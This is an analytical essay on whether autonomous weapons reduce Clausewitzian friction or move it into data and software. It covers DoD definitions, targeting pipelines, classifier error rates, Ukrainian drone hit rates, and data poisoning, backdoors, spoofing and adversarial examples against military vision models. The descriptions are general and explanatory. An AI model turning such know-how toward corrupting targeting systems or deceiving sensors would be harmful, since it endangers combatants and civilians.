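# Battlefield friction and data integrity in autonomous military systems

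## What friction means and how autonomous weapons depend on data

Friction is a term in military theory for the danger, exertion, uncertainty and chance that make action in war fall short of the plan. It comes from the Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831), whose unfinished book, *On War*, was published after his death. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Much of the friction Clausewitz described arises in people, who get tired, become afraid and pass on false reports. Using a weapon that needs fewer people might reduce this friction, but the weapon depends on data at every step from launch to strike, and that data can be wrong, out of date or corrupted by an enemy. Military writers disagree about whether autonomy removes friction or moves it into machines and their data.

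### Friction in *On War*

Clausewitz wrote in *On War* that "everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult." He gave the example of a traveller who expects to cover the last two stages of a day's journey before night, an easy four or five leagues on a good road with hired horses. At the next-to-last station he finds no horses, or bad ones. Then he meets hills, poor roads and darkness, and is glad to reach a miserable lodging. Each obstacle is unremarkable alone, but together they produce friction, and Clausewitz thought that nobody who had not seen war could imagine the total.

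Clausewitz observed that a battalion is made up of individual men, and that even the least important of them can delay it. It therefore doesn't turn as smoothly as a beam on an iron pin, which is how theory describes a disciplined battalion under a zealous commander. A machine has friction at a few points of contact that an engineer can find, but in an army every individual is a source of friction.

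Danger and physical exertion make all this worse, and Clausewitz gave each a short chapter. In the chapter on danger, he describes a novice approaching the fighting. The novice first joins the general's staff on a hill where shells are bursting, then goes forward to a brigadier who keeps carefully behind a house or a tree, and finally reaches the infantry, where musket balls pass within an inch of the head. Clausewitz thought only an extraordinary man could go through this for the first time and still make quick decisions. In the chapter on exertion, he argues that if people could give opinions on a war only while numb with frost or faint from thirst and hunger, fewer of their judgements would be correct.

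Reports introduce uncertainty. Clausewitz wrote that much of the information that reaches a commander is contradictory, more of it is false, and most of it is doubtful. He added that a commander is lucky when reports contradict one another, because the contradiction prompts him to check them. It is more dangerous when each false report seems to confirm the last, until he acts in haste on a picture that is wrong throughout. Both points are relevant to any system that combines data.

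Clausewitz uses the weather as his example of chance. Fog hides the enemy or keeps a battery from firing at the right moment. Rain turns a three-hour march into an eight-hour one and leaves the cavalry stuck in heavy ground. *‘Shadows of Uncertainty’ (2010)*, an article on Clausewitz's treatment of chance, stresses that for him it could also open opportunities for a commander able to use them.

Clausewitz uses "friction" in a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, it means the many small mishaps that delay a traveller or a battalion. At the end of Book One, he groups danger, exertion, information and these mishaps together as "general friction", and later writers usually have this broad sense in mind. He knew of only one thing that reduces it, an army's habituation to war, which no general can supply at will. Peacetime exercises are a weak substitute, but he wanted them to include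 some of the causes of friction so that soldiers would not be astonished and perplexed by them for the first time in battle.

American officers tend to speak of "fog and friction" together, according to Barry Watts, a retired US Air Force officer who argues in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (2004) that technology is unlikely to eliminate either. The phrase "fog of war" is not Clausewitz's. According to *The fog of war*, an article on the expression's origin, it is usually credited to a British colonel, Sir Lonsdale Hale, who used it in 1896 for a commander's ignorance of the real strength and position of both his enemies and his friends. The nearest sentence in *On War*, in the translation given in Geographical Imaginations' *The fog-horn of war*, describes three quarters of the factors behind action as "wrapped in a fog of greater or lesser uncertainty". Friction is a major theme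 of the book, as van der Hoeven (2024) wrote in a column for the Dutch journal *Militaire Spectator*. Fog in Hale's sense covers only the uncertainty in friction, which also includes physical obstacles, such as mud, that can stop cavalry even when the commander has a perfect view of the battlefield.

### Relative friction

Both sides in a war suffer friction, and the difference between their amounts, called relative friction, matters more than either amount alone. An army whose reports arrive two hours late has an advantage if the enemy's arrive six hours late, but is at a disadvantage if they arrive in ten minutes.

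Clausewitz wrote mostly about reducing one's own friction, and the American fighter pilot and theorist John Boyd complained about this in the margins of his copy of *On War*. Garard (2023), in *Reconsidering Clausewitz on Friction*, quotes Boyd asking why not also "magnify friction for the adversary commanders". Garard, a former US Marine officer, thinks Boyd misread the concept. On her reading, friction is a condition of fighting that opens a gap between a plan and its execution, and no one can use it as a weapon. She grants, however, that an adversary can create situations that induce more of it, and the idea of relative friction requires only that. Clausewitz himself made at least one such comparison. He wrote that peacetime exercises are a weak substitute for real experience of war but still give an army an advantage over those that train only by mechanical routine.

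Watts's working hypothesis is that an advantage in friction, like an advantage in technology, gives its holder more options, the opponent fewer, or both. He proposed two possible measures of the size of that advantage, the time each side takes to complete a decision cycle and the number of workable options each has left. Both are hard to measure in a real battle, but they show what to consider when judging an autonomous weapon. A drone that fails often may still be an advantage if the enemy's forces fail more often, or if its arrival leaves the enemy with fewer options.

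### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The U.S. Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that there is no internationally agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The most widely quoted definition comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a directive first issued in 2012. A presidential memorandum ordered its revision in June 2026. The directive defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This definition depends on the human's role rather than the technology's sophistication, so a crude device can qualify even when a very sophisticated one does not.

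The directive also defines semi-autonomous weapon systems, which engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The software may find and track possible targets, alert the operator to them, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the munition to its target, but the operator must choose what to attack. Under the directive's glossary, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a particular model of tank does not. So an officer who picks out one column and launches a homing missile at it is using a semi-autonomous weapon, while an officer who sends a drone into a valley to attack any tank of a given model is using an autonomous one. A weapon that can proceed without further input is autonomous even if an operator can watch and override it, and the department calls that kind "operator-supervised".

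Software that only advises people differs from an autonomous weapon because it can show a commander a false target but cannot strike it. Ukraine's battlefield management system, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew up for soldiers in Donbas. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Delta now takes in feeds from reconnaissance drones, commercial satellites and acoustic sensors, along with reports that civilians send through a chatbot. In a typical strike by a small piloted drone, a commander still decides whether to engage.

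The line between autonomous weapons and advisory software is not always clear. The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, and CSIS objects that officials therefore look for autonomy in the drone and overlook the software that commands it. CSIS argues that if this software comes to assign targets and order strikes without an operator, it selects and engages targets in the directive's sense and should count as a weapon. The argument is persuasive for software that acts on its own choices, but it does not make a program that presents a list to an officer a weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people who use the categories interchangeably risk dangerous oversights when they deploy the systems. The distinction also matters because a data error in an autonomous weapon can lead directly to a strike, whereas one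 in an advisory system leads to a strike only if a person acts on it.

The directive also defines failure broadly, as an "actual or perceived" loss of intended function or an inability to perform as the designers intended. The causes it lists include enemy actions such as jamming, spoofing, decoys, cyber-attack and infiltration of the industrial supply chain, as well as malfunctions, human error, coding errors, poor communications and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. The list has barely changed since the first version, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when it came out in 2012. Clausewitz would have recognised most of these causes as friction. The department most wants to avoid an "unintended engagement", the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. It wants to keep that risk at an acceptable level, which the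 glossary says does not mean eliminating it by never engaging a target.

### From sensor to strike

A small attack drone might have to find and destroy an armoured vehicle in the countryside with no link to an operator after launch. According to CSIS, a fully autonomous drone of this kind would have to plan its route, navigate without GPS, find and identify the target, and choose how to strike. CSIS writes that no one has yet fielded a drone that can do all of this and that Russia's V2U comes closest, but a few pages later it describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Individual capabilities, such as automatic target recognition and help with navigation, are already routine in Ukraine.

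The drone first has to sense its surroundings. A camera turns light into a grid of numbers many times a second, and a thermal camera does the same with heat. Each reading is useful only with an accurate timestamp and calibration data, which record the lens's distortion and the camera's angle on the airframe. Without calibration data, the software cannot convert a spot in the picture into a direction in the world.

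Autonomous weapons also need position data. A satellite navigation receiver calculates its location from the time signals take to arrive from at least four satellites and from the orbits those satellites broadcast. An enemy can jam the receiver by drowning out the signals, or spoof it by sending false ones that it accepts as real. Without satellite signals, a drone can estimate its position by adding up the movements its motion sensors record, but small errors accumulate with distance. It can also match the view below against stored pictures, as long as the ground still resembles them.

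A machine-learning model usually handles detection and classification. It is a program whose internal settings engineers fit to a large set of examples instead of writing them by hand. For each frame, the model produces boxes around possible objects and gives each box a label and a score, such as "tank, 0.83". The score resembles a probability, but its reliability depends on the examples used to fit the model. Tracking software then links the boxes from frame to frame to follow each object. Tracking requires the time of each frame and the drone's own motion, and the software can follow the wrong vehicle after two cross behind a tree.

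The step engineers call the decision is a series of comparisons. The software checks the label and score against a threshold, the object's location against the permitted area and a list of protected sites, and the clock against the permitted period. People prepared the threshold, area, list and period before launch. If every check passes, the drone attacks, and it needs an up-to-date estimate of the target's position relative to its own until impact. The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area its commanders intended, or else break off or obtain more input from an operator. A drone can meet that requirement only as well as it can determine its location and the time.

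An error in one step therefore carries into the steps that follow. Suppose a protected zone begins at a road and runs south, and a vehicle stands 100 metres inside it. The drone's estimate of its own position is 200 metres too far north. Because the software works out the vehicle's location from the drone's, it places the vehicle 100 metres north of the road, outside the zone. The drone then attacks inside the zone, even though the camera worked, the model labelled the vehicle correctly, and the check against the protected list ran as programmed.

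### Training, use and the two kinds of error

Engineers train a machine-learning model by showing it labelled examples (the training data) and adjusting its settings until its answers match the labels well enough. In use, the settings normally stay fixed, and the model applies them to whatever the sensors deliver. A drone in flight thus relies on training data from months or years earlier, maps and lists that staff loaded before the mission, and live readings. A fault in any of these can produce the same wrong strike, but who could have caught it, and when, depends on which data was faulty.

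A classifier can be wrong in two directions. A false positive is an object that it labels a target when it is not one. A false negative is a target that it misses. Suppose a detector surveys 1,000 vehicles, of which 40 are military and 960 civilian, and produces these results:

| | Labelled military | Labelled civilian |
|---|---|---|
| 40 military vehicles | 36 correct | 4 false negatives |
| 960 civilian vehicles | 48 false positives | 912 correct |

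The detector classifies 948 of 1,000 vehicles correctly, or nearly 95 per cent, but more than half of the vehicles it labels military (48 of 84) are civilian. Engineers can require a higher score before the software accepts a target, which usually reduces false positives but increases false negatives. No setting eliminates both unless the model separates the two groups perfectly. Interpreting an accuracy figure also requires knowing the mix of objects the detector encounters. In a town where only 4 vehicles in 1,000 are military, the same detector with the same error rates would produce about 50 false alarms for every three or four military vehicles it correctly identified.

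### Four ways data goes wrong

Data has integrity when it is accurate, current and free of unauthorised change. The simplest way to lose integrity is through outdated or mistaken records. An analyst might mark a building as a barracks, and nobody corrects the entry after the soldiers leave and a school moves in, or someone might mistype a coordinate. A weapon that relies on such a record may work perfectly and still strike the wrong place, without any enemy interference. False reports are an old problem in war, but a database entry gives no sign of doubt or of where it came from unless somebody has recorded it.

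Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it meets in use. A model trained on examples of clean tanks on dry summer ground may do badly with tanks under snow, or with tanks whose crews have welded metal cages over the turrets. Distribution shift fits awkwardly with the other data problems, because every item of data can be accurate, current and untouched while the examples still fail to match the battlefield. Clausewitz's advice about exercises, that a soldier should not meet perplexing things for the first time in war, also applies to models. The directive's phrase "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" describes much the same problem. The directive also requires that a regime for monitoring changes in the operating environment and in data inputs be in place before fielding.

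An enemy can also deceive the sensors while the weapon is in use. Spoofing feeds false signals to a navigation receiver, and a decoy, such as an inflatable tank, fools a camera. A subtler method is the adversarial example, an input altered by calculation so that a model misreads it, perhaps with a pattern that a person would take for dirt or camouflage. Often the sensor is working properly and accurately records a scene that the enemy has arranged. Jamming also attacks a live signal, but it leaves the weapon without a reading rather than giving it a false one.

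Data poisoning means inserting or altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. An enemy may finish doing this long before the weapon reaches a unit. The directive's list of causes does not include training data; the nearest entry is infiltration of the supply chain. Some poisoning simply makes a model less accurate, and ordinary testing has a fair chance of revealing that. A backdoor, which is a poisoned behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears, such as a particular marking on a vehicle, is harder to find. A model with a backdoor can score as well as a clean model on every test image without the trigger.

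## The case that autonomy reduces friction

Supporters of autonomous weapons can accept that data goes wrong in these ways. They argue that people make mistakes more often and are harder to correct, so an army that hands tasks to machines should suffer less friction. The modest version of this claim is that autonomy leaves one side with less friction than its enemy, and the strong version is that friction disappears. Writers on the subject sometimes shift from the modest version to the strong one, but evidence for the first gives little support to the second.

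### From Owens to hyperwar

Admiral William Owens, the second-ranking officer in the US armed forces in the mid-1990s, made both claims. Watts traces the forecast that American commanders would "see and understand everything on a battlefield" to a January 1995 news report on Owens. The plan was to connect existing sensors and weapons so that US forces could track nearly every object of military interest in a cube of space about 200 nautical miles on a side. Later that year, in his introduction to Johnson and Libicki's *Dominant Battlespace Knowledge*, Owens was more careful. He agreed with his critics that war is chaotic and that weapons will never work flawlessly. He wrote that his "system of systems" would "reduce the fog and friction of war faced by the U.S. military" and so give it a radically better edge, at least as long as the opponent had nothing similar.

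Owens developed the idea in *Lifting the Fog of War* (2000), and readers mostly took the strong claim from it. Publishers Weekly's review described him as optimistic about eliminating "fog and friction". McMaster, then an army lieutenant colonel and a severe critic of the idea, wrote in *Crack in the Foundation* (2003) that the Pentagon's planners had accepted the strong claim too, and that their official concepts for future war assumed near-certainty throughout. He quoted one definition in which US forces could predict the enemy's next actions "with a very high degree of confidence".

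Owens wanted commanders to know more, but he still expected them to decide. Schrage (2001) objected in *War's Coming Digital Fog* that people who see the same data still disagree about it. Financial traders, for example, have nearly perfect information about prices, yet some buy while others sell.

One way around that objection is to take people out of the decision as well. In 2017 the naval magazine *Proceedings* published "On Hyperwar", by John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, founder of the AI company SparkCognition. The article defines hyperwar as conflict in which "human decision making is almost entirely absent" from the observe-orient-decide-act loop (quoted by the American Security Project). That loop is John Boyd's model of how a fighter takes in a situation and responds to it. C4ISRNET (2017) summarised the article's scenarios as swarms of autonomous weapons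 fighting on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks. Elsewhere Husain and Allen predicted "the minimization of human decision-making" in most of the processes of waging war.

Hyperwar is mainly a theory of speed, so it fits Watts's proposal to measure friction by how long each side takes to decide. The side that decides faster acts on fresher information, while its enemy responds to a situation that has already changed. Hyperwar fits the strong claim poorly, because a 2018 follow-up from the U.S. Naval Institute expected such wars to unfold "at speeds we cannot fully anticipate", and a war that nobody can anticipate still has plenty of friction.

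By 2026, versions of this view had reached senior officials. In April, three months after the Defense Department issued a new AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that the department would soon announce a "sub-unified command for autonomous warfare". CSIS reported that the department's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million and that the budget request for 2027 was roughly $54 billion. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll praised Ukraine's Delta software to senators for joining "every single drone, every sensor, and every shooting platform" in one network, which is close to what Owens had wanted thirty years earlier.

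Ukrainian officers have a more pressing reason, which is to take soldiers out of direct combat because Russia has far more of them. Officials, soldiers and manufacturers repeatedly gave Kateryna Bondar this aim in the dozens of interviews she drew on for CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). Developers share the aim and also profit from it. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, told UNITED24 Media that massively scalable drone autonomy is "the single most important defense technology of this decade".

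### Why a machine might suffer less friction

The argument starts from Clausewitz's list of the sources of friction, most of which are human. Watts added that humans have evolved limits that will produce friction for as long as they fight, and he used air combat data to show how much the outcome depends on the person in the loop. He offered this as a reason to think friction is permanent. A supporter of autonomy can accept these points and conclude instead that an army should put fewer people in the loop.

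The pilot of a small first-person-view (FPV) drone watches its camera feed and controls pitch, roll, yaw and throttle by hand, knowing that the enemy may find and shell the position. Bondar reports that the signal can lag by two to three seconds. A truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour covers 22 to 33 metres in that time, so the pilot is steering towards a place the truck has already left. Software on the drone avoids the radio delay, and its aim is not affected by shelling near the pilot or by the pilot's fatigue after repeated flights. It also makes the army less dependent on rare skill, because soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day.

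Machines can also process more data than people can. The sensors Owens hoped for now exist in large numbers, and CSIS argues that human operators cannot keep up with the data they will produce. Bondar estimates that AI replaces 99 per cent of the human labour in extracting intelligence from sound and text. Software that recognises targets from a drone once worked at about 300 metres and now averages a kilometre in combat. These capabilities reduce friction from reports nobody had time to read, but whether they reduce friction from false reports depends on the software's accuracy.

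The clearest gain from autonomy is that it reduces a drone's dependence on the radio link to its pilot, which CSIS calls the "tether". Enemy jamming, hills and the curve of the Earth can all cut this link. Friendly jamming also cuts it, according to Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, whom Bondar cites as commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces. Russian units place portable jammers around valuable equipment. Each jammer covers a radius of 200 to 300 metres, so a piloted drone tends to lose its link just before it hits.

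Terminal guidance, also called last-mile guidance, deals with this by having the drone fly the last stage itself. The pilot flies it to the area, finds a target in an enlarged part of the picture and flips a switch. One algorithm then follows the target from frame to frame while another flies the drone. RBC-Ukraine, citing *Le Monde*, reports that The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module handles the final 400 to 500 metres. The pilot can therefore lock on from outside the jammer's radius, and losing the link inside it no longer makes the drone miss. Another system, the VGI-9, has a cruise mode that holds height, speed and direction while the drone crosses a jammed area on the way.

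This autonomy removes a real source of friction, but a pilot who cannot reach the drone also cannot call it off. It also does not solve the separate problem of satellite navigation jamming. Another remedy is to control the drone through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which no jammer can affect. A Ukrainian pilot told Euromaidan Press that he expected cable-guided drones to spread. His unit had tried AI targeting and found it "raw, unfinished tech" that coped badly with a vehicle on uneven ground.

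Clausewitz's one remedy for friction is habituation to war, which each soldier has to acquire separately, whereas developers can copy improved software. Ukrainian companies train small models on few examples so they can retrain them quickly when the Russians change their decoys or camouflage, and Startup Reporter's *Ukrainian Defence Tech Startup The Fourth Law Raises Funding* mentions updates sent to TFL-1 modules over the air. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats such updates as a danger, because new capabilities could spread across units faster than anyone writes rules for them.

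In practice, a correction reaches every copy quickly only when the machines are identical. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone, and the makers of one targeting kit, ZIR, told Bondar that fitting it to a new type takes several weeks to a month.

These steps support the modest claim fairly well but not the strong one, because people were never the only source of friction. Bondar's list of obstacles includes sensors that malfunction in harsh weather, and fog hides a vehicle from a camera much as it hid the enemy from Clausewitz's gunners. The modest claim is also subject to Owens's condition. Russia is developing autonomous drones too, and if both sides remove the same friction at the same rate, neither gains an advantage.

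### Hit rates with and without the software

Terminal guidance offers the best available test of the modest claim, because Ukrainian units fly similar drones with and without it. The most widely repeated figures come from Bondar, who reported that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, so that units could use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are estimates from interviews, not a tally of launches and hits, though people in several military organisations and companies agreed on them.

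Bondar summarised the gain as three to four times, which is cautious given that her own ranges imply a gain of between 3.5 times (from 20 to 70 per cent) and eight times (from 10 to 80 per cent). But the gain depends heavily on the pilot's skill. Her interviewees said that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time by hand, so software that reached 70 to 80 per cent would multiply their success rate by 1.4 to 2.7. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026) gives a more recent baseline of 20 to 50 per cent for FPV drones in general, but describes the data as fragmentary and widely varying between units.

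Newer figures for guided drones mostly concern particular products. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* covered the TFL-1. DroneXL (2026) described the Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, a France 24 story carried by Modern Ghana, covered the Hornet, a Ukrainian drone that attacks supply convoys.

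| System | Reported success | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| TFL-1, early tests | 10 of 10 launches | Early test data, in UAS Vision |
| TFL-1, first combat uses | About half of 20 | Ukraine's Nemesis brigade, in UAS Vision |
| Bumblebee | Over 70 per cent | A sales pamphlet, in DroneXL |
| Hornet | Above 80 per cent | A Russian Telegram channel, in Modern Ghana |

The two TFL-1 results are the most informative because they include the number of attempts. A module with a true hit rate of 75 per cent would still score ten out of ten in about one of every eighteen ten-attempt tests, so the tests cannot establish a rate near 100 per cent. Ten hits in twenty combat uses would fit a true rate anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent. Even so, half is far better than the 10 to 20 per cent that Bondar gives for ordinary flights, though it does not exceed what the most skilled pilots she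 describes achieve by hand. The Hornet figure is unusual because it comes from the enemy, who has no commercial interest in promoting the drone, though analysts who warn soldiers about a weapon have their own reasons to make it sound dangerous.

The Fourth Law claims less than Bondar's interviewees did. In September 2025 Azhnyuk said in an article by Litnarovych that the module had made strikes two to four times as effective. *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone* (Smith, 2026) reported the same range from the makers of a newer model. Defence Matters noted that no third party had verified the company's figures and that nobody had published false-lock rates, meaning how often the software locks onto the wrong object. Those rates matter because guiding a drone accurately into the wrong truck shifts friction elsewhere without removing it.

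Selection may inflate all of these numbers. In 2024 Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-guided drones, 0.5 per cent of the total according to Breaking Defense (2025). An army has good reason to give such scarce equipment to its better crews and save it for large, visible targets such as tanks, against which the software also works best. Selection could also lower the numbers, if crews keep the guided drones for places where jamming makes ordinary ones useless. The success rate also depends on where the count starts. If a unit launches 100 drones, 40 crash or find no target, 60 lock on and 45 hit, the rate is 75 per cent counted from lock-on and 45 per cent counted from launch. To measure the software's effect, the same crews would have to fly against similar targets with it switched on and off at random, and count every launch.

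Wider use has not yet made clear how much the software helps. DroneXL (2026) wrote in July that last-mile targeting was already standard practice across Ukraine's FPV fleet in October 2025. If that is right, and if the software lifts success to 70 or 80 per cent, typical rates in 2026 should be well above the 20 to 50 per cent that *Modeling the Lethality* reports. Perhaps "standard practice" overstates how many drones carry the software, or the 20 to 50 per cent figure rests on older flights, or Russian defences have improved. The gain may also be smaller for ordinary units than for the first ones that tried it. Some improvement over average pilots still seems likely, since enemies, sellers and users all report one, but the evidence supports a doubling of the success rate better than a fourfold increase.

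### The test near Bakhmut

With terminal guidance, a person still picks the target, but an account made public in June 2026 describes a Ukrainian test in which no one did. According to Small Wars Journal, ten drones flew near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024. In what the report called "Terminator mode", they cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard software, and attacked Russian soldiers without human input. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, puts the death toll at two or more and says this was probably the first time autonomous drones killed people.

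The only source for the account is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it and officially prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of an attack. Bondar wrote in March 2025, months after the test supposedly took place, that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield, but Bondar could easily have missed an unannounced trial of ten drones.

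If the account is accurate, the test removed every source of friction that depends on a pilot or a radio. But it is little evidence of how reliably the drones worked, because there is no published figure for how many of the ten hit anything or for how the same software had performed before. Kokhanovskyy made what sounds like the strong claim, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", about a selected area, and the selection may account for much of his confidence. Where commanders are sure that only enemy soldiers are present, the software has to find people but not distinguish between them.

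### Whether a narrow task is enough

Sceptics can object that all these gains come from narrow tasks. Keeping a truck centred in the picture for 400 metres is a small part of fighting, and the pilot has already done the harder part by choosing the truck. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) takes a sceptical view of Russian and Ukrainian efforts up to June of that year.

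Supporters reasonably reply that a weapon needs to perform only a narrow task. A homing torpedo, for example, needs no information about naval strategy to hit its target. Commanders understand the wider situation and give the weapon only an area, a time period and a type of target. The Fourth Law's plan for full autonomy follows this logic by dividing the work into five functions: steering into a target, dropping a bomb, finding targets, navigating without satellites, and taking off and landing. Engineers can build and test each function separately.

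The five functions then have to work one after another, so small failure rates compound. If each succeeds 95 per cent of the time, independently of the rest, the whole mission succeeds about 77 per cent of the time, which would still be a higher rate than most pilots achieve. But the individual rates also depend on the enemy. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* multiplies the success rates for the stages of an FPV attack in the same way. With its illustrative values, the chance of disabling an armoured vehicle falls from 50 per cent against a weak opponent to 19 per cent against one with jammers, interceptors and added armour.

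A weapon may also have to carry out a narrow task in complex surroundings. Castellanos-Jankiewicz recounts that in July 2026 Russian operators sent a drone with experimental AI guidance to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. The drone, which had no link to an operator, failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians, killing three. The reply about narrow tasks is therefore most convincing on an emptied strip of front line, where commanders can keep the surroundings almost as simple as the task. It is weaker in a town, or against an enemy who has worked out what the software looks for.

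## The case that autonomy moves friction into machines and their data

Critics of autonomous weapons can accept every hit rate cited in the weapons' favour and still object that a drone without a pilot depends on people. These people now work further from the fighting, where they collect its training data, write its software and load its maps. Their mistakes show up later, in combat, when there may be nobody in a position to notice them. On this view, autonomy moves friction into machines and their data, and some of it becomes harder to see and affects many weapons at once.

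Gardner (2024) argues in *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War* that new sensors, networks, computing and autonomy appear to reduce some kinds of friction, but they amplify others and may introduce new ones. Gardner expects friction to last as long as people are involved in war, which leaves open what happens as their involvement shrinks. An older argument by Watts is more useful here because it divides friction into sources that can be checked one at a time.

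### Three sources of friction, tested on machines

Watts drew eight sources of friction from Clausewitz and then reduced them to three: human physical and mental limits, the dispersal of information, and the nonlinearity of combat, where small differences can have very large effects. But he was writing about people with better equipment, which is a different case from a weapon that selects its own targets.

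His evidence for human limits includes a historian's remark that soldiers in the Confederate Army of Northern Virginia could stand almost anything for four days but would crack on the fifth. The coalition's ground offensive against Iraq in 1991 lasted 100 hours, just over four days. By its last night, exhausted American commanders were losing track of their own units, and a British division had started issuing written orders because tired officers might confuse spoken ones. The drone itself does not tire, although the technicians who prepare it do. Engineers can raise the limits of its battery, processor and camera, but nobody can reduce the human need for sleep.

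Watts borrowed the idea of dispersed information from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central planner could run an economy well because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people and some of it comes into being only when they make their choices. The same problem arises in war. In 1991 coalition aircraft could drop laser-guided bombs very accurately, but by the last days of the war planners had identified fewer than half of the sites in Iraq's nuclear programme. They also could not tell whether they had destroyed enough of the Republican Guard to stop it threatening Iraq's neighbours until October 1994, when surviving tank units moved towards Kuwait again.

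A network of drones can pool its sightings in seconds, so information is less scattered across the battlefield. But the network cannot collect information about a decision the enemy has not yet made. The historian Williamson Murray, whom Hoffman quotes in *Will War's Nature Change in the Seventh Military Revolution?*, wrote that "no amount of computing power" can anticipate how an enemy will adapt. Some knowledge also never reaches a database, because people use it without spelling it out. A sergeant may know, for example, that the truck behind the school delivers bread every morning. A pilot sitting beside him might learn this in time, but a drone could use it only if somebody had recorded it.

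The evidence for nonlinearity comes from a computer model that James Dewar, James Gillogly and Mario Juncosa published at the RAND Corporation in 1991. Two armies, Blue and Red, wear each other down in small steps. If B and R are their sizes at step *n*, then

B(n+1) = B(n) − R(n)/2048 and R(n+1) = R(n) − B(n)/512.

Each Blue soldier is therefore four times as deadly as each Red one. A side calls for 300 reinforcements when its losses or the ratio between the armies crosses a set threshold, and withdraws when a worse threshold is crossed. With 830 Blue soldiers at the start, Blue wins until Red starts with about 2,700, and Red wins from then on. But with 500 Blue soldiers, Red can win with as few as 884 and lose with as many as 1,623, and the winner changes repeatedly in between. A few extra soldiers at the start can change when a side crosses its threshold, and therefore how the battle stands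 when reinforcements arrive. Fixing the reinforcements in advance generally eliminated the reversals.

This source of friction carries over to machines almost unchanged. An autonomous weapon also acts when a number crosses a threshold, and two networks of such weapons would react to each other much faster than two armies do. The RAND researchers cautioned against assuming that mathematical chaos and the chaos of war are connected. Their model shows that very simple rules can make combat unpredictable, but not how often this happens in real battles.

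Watts went further and predicted that friction held down in some areas "will simply balloon in others". That prediction is harder to defend. One of his examples is IBM, whose executives did not foresee how quickly personal computers would damage its mainframe business. The example is good evidence that people fail to predict a technology's effects, but a new kind of friction could be unpredictable and still be smaller than the old kind.

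### Cheap prediction, scarce data and judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) offer an economic account of where the new friction would appear. In *Prediction and Judgment*, they argue that machine learning makes prediction cheap. By "prediction" they mean filling in any missing information, including the label on an object in a picture. When something becomes cheaper, the things people need to use with it become more valuable, as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. For prediction, those things are good data and clear judgment about what to aim for.

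*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) uses a weather forecast to illustrate the division between prediction and judgment. A forecast can give the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much a person minds getting wet. Likewise, a drone's model can label an object "tank, 0.83", but somebody has to decide how many mistaken strikes are acceptable for each tank destroyed before there is a sensible way to set the confidence threshold for a strike. Goldfarb and Lindsay think that both data and judgment may be scarce in war, and expect "organizational friction" and "chronic controversy" as a result.

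Lindsay tests this against eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell list as suiting machine learning. They include many examples paired with correct answers, clear feedback, and a pattern that does not change quickly. War meets few of them, though armies tolerate error more easily than many businesses. If autonomous weapons make war change faster, they undermine the stability they need. Feedback is especially hard to get from an attack drone because it destroys itself on impact, so something else must be watching to record what it hit.

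Much of this argument concerns command decisions, but a narrow task meets more of the conditions. Following a truck for 400 metres has a clear input and output, and crews can record plenty of examples. Lindsay accepts that military AI works when an organisation has made the problem stable and well defined. Much of the friction moves into the work of keeping it that way. The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* predicts that armed forces relying on AI will become more complex, and that junior personnel will take more responsibility for keeping the systems in line with military objectives.

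Some of that work is repair. Lindsay revisits the objections of David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in 1985 from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile shield. Parnas observed that military software becomes reliable only because people fix it in the field. Programmers flew out to navy ships by helicopter, and trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A missile defence battle would last 30 to 90 minutes, too short for such repairs. Ukrainian drone makers have more time, since units fly every day and can report what went wrong. Parnas's objection therefore applies less to them than to weapons that a country stores for the first day of a war.

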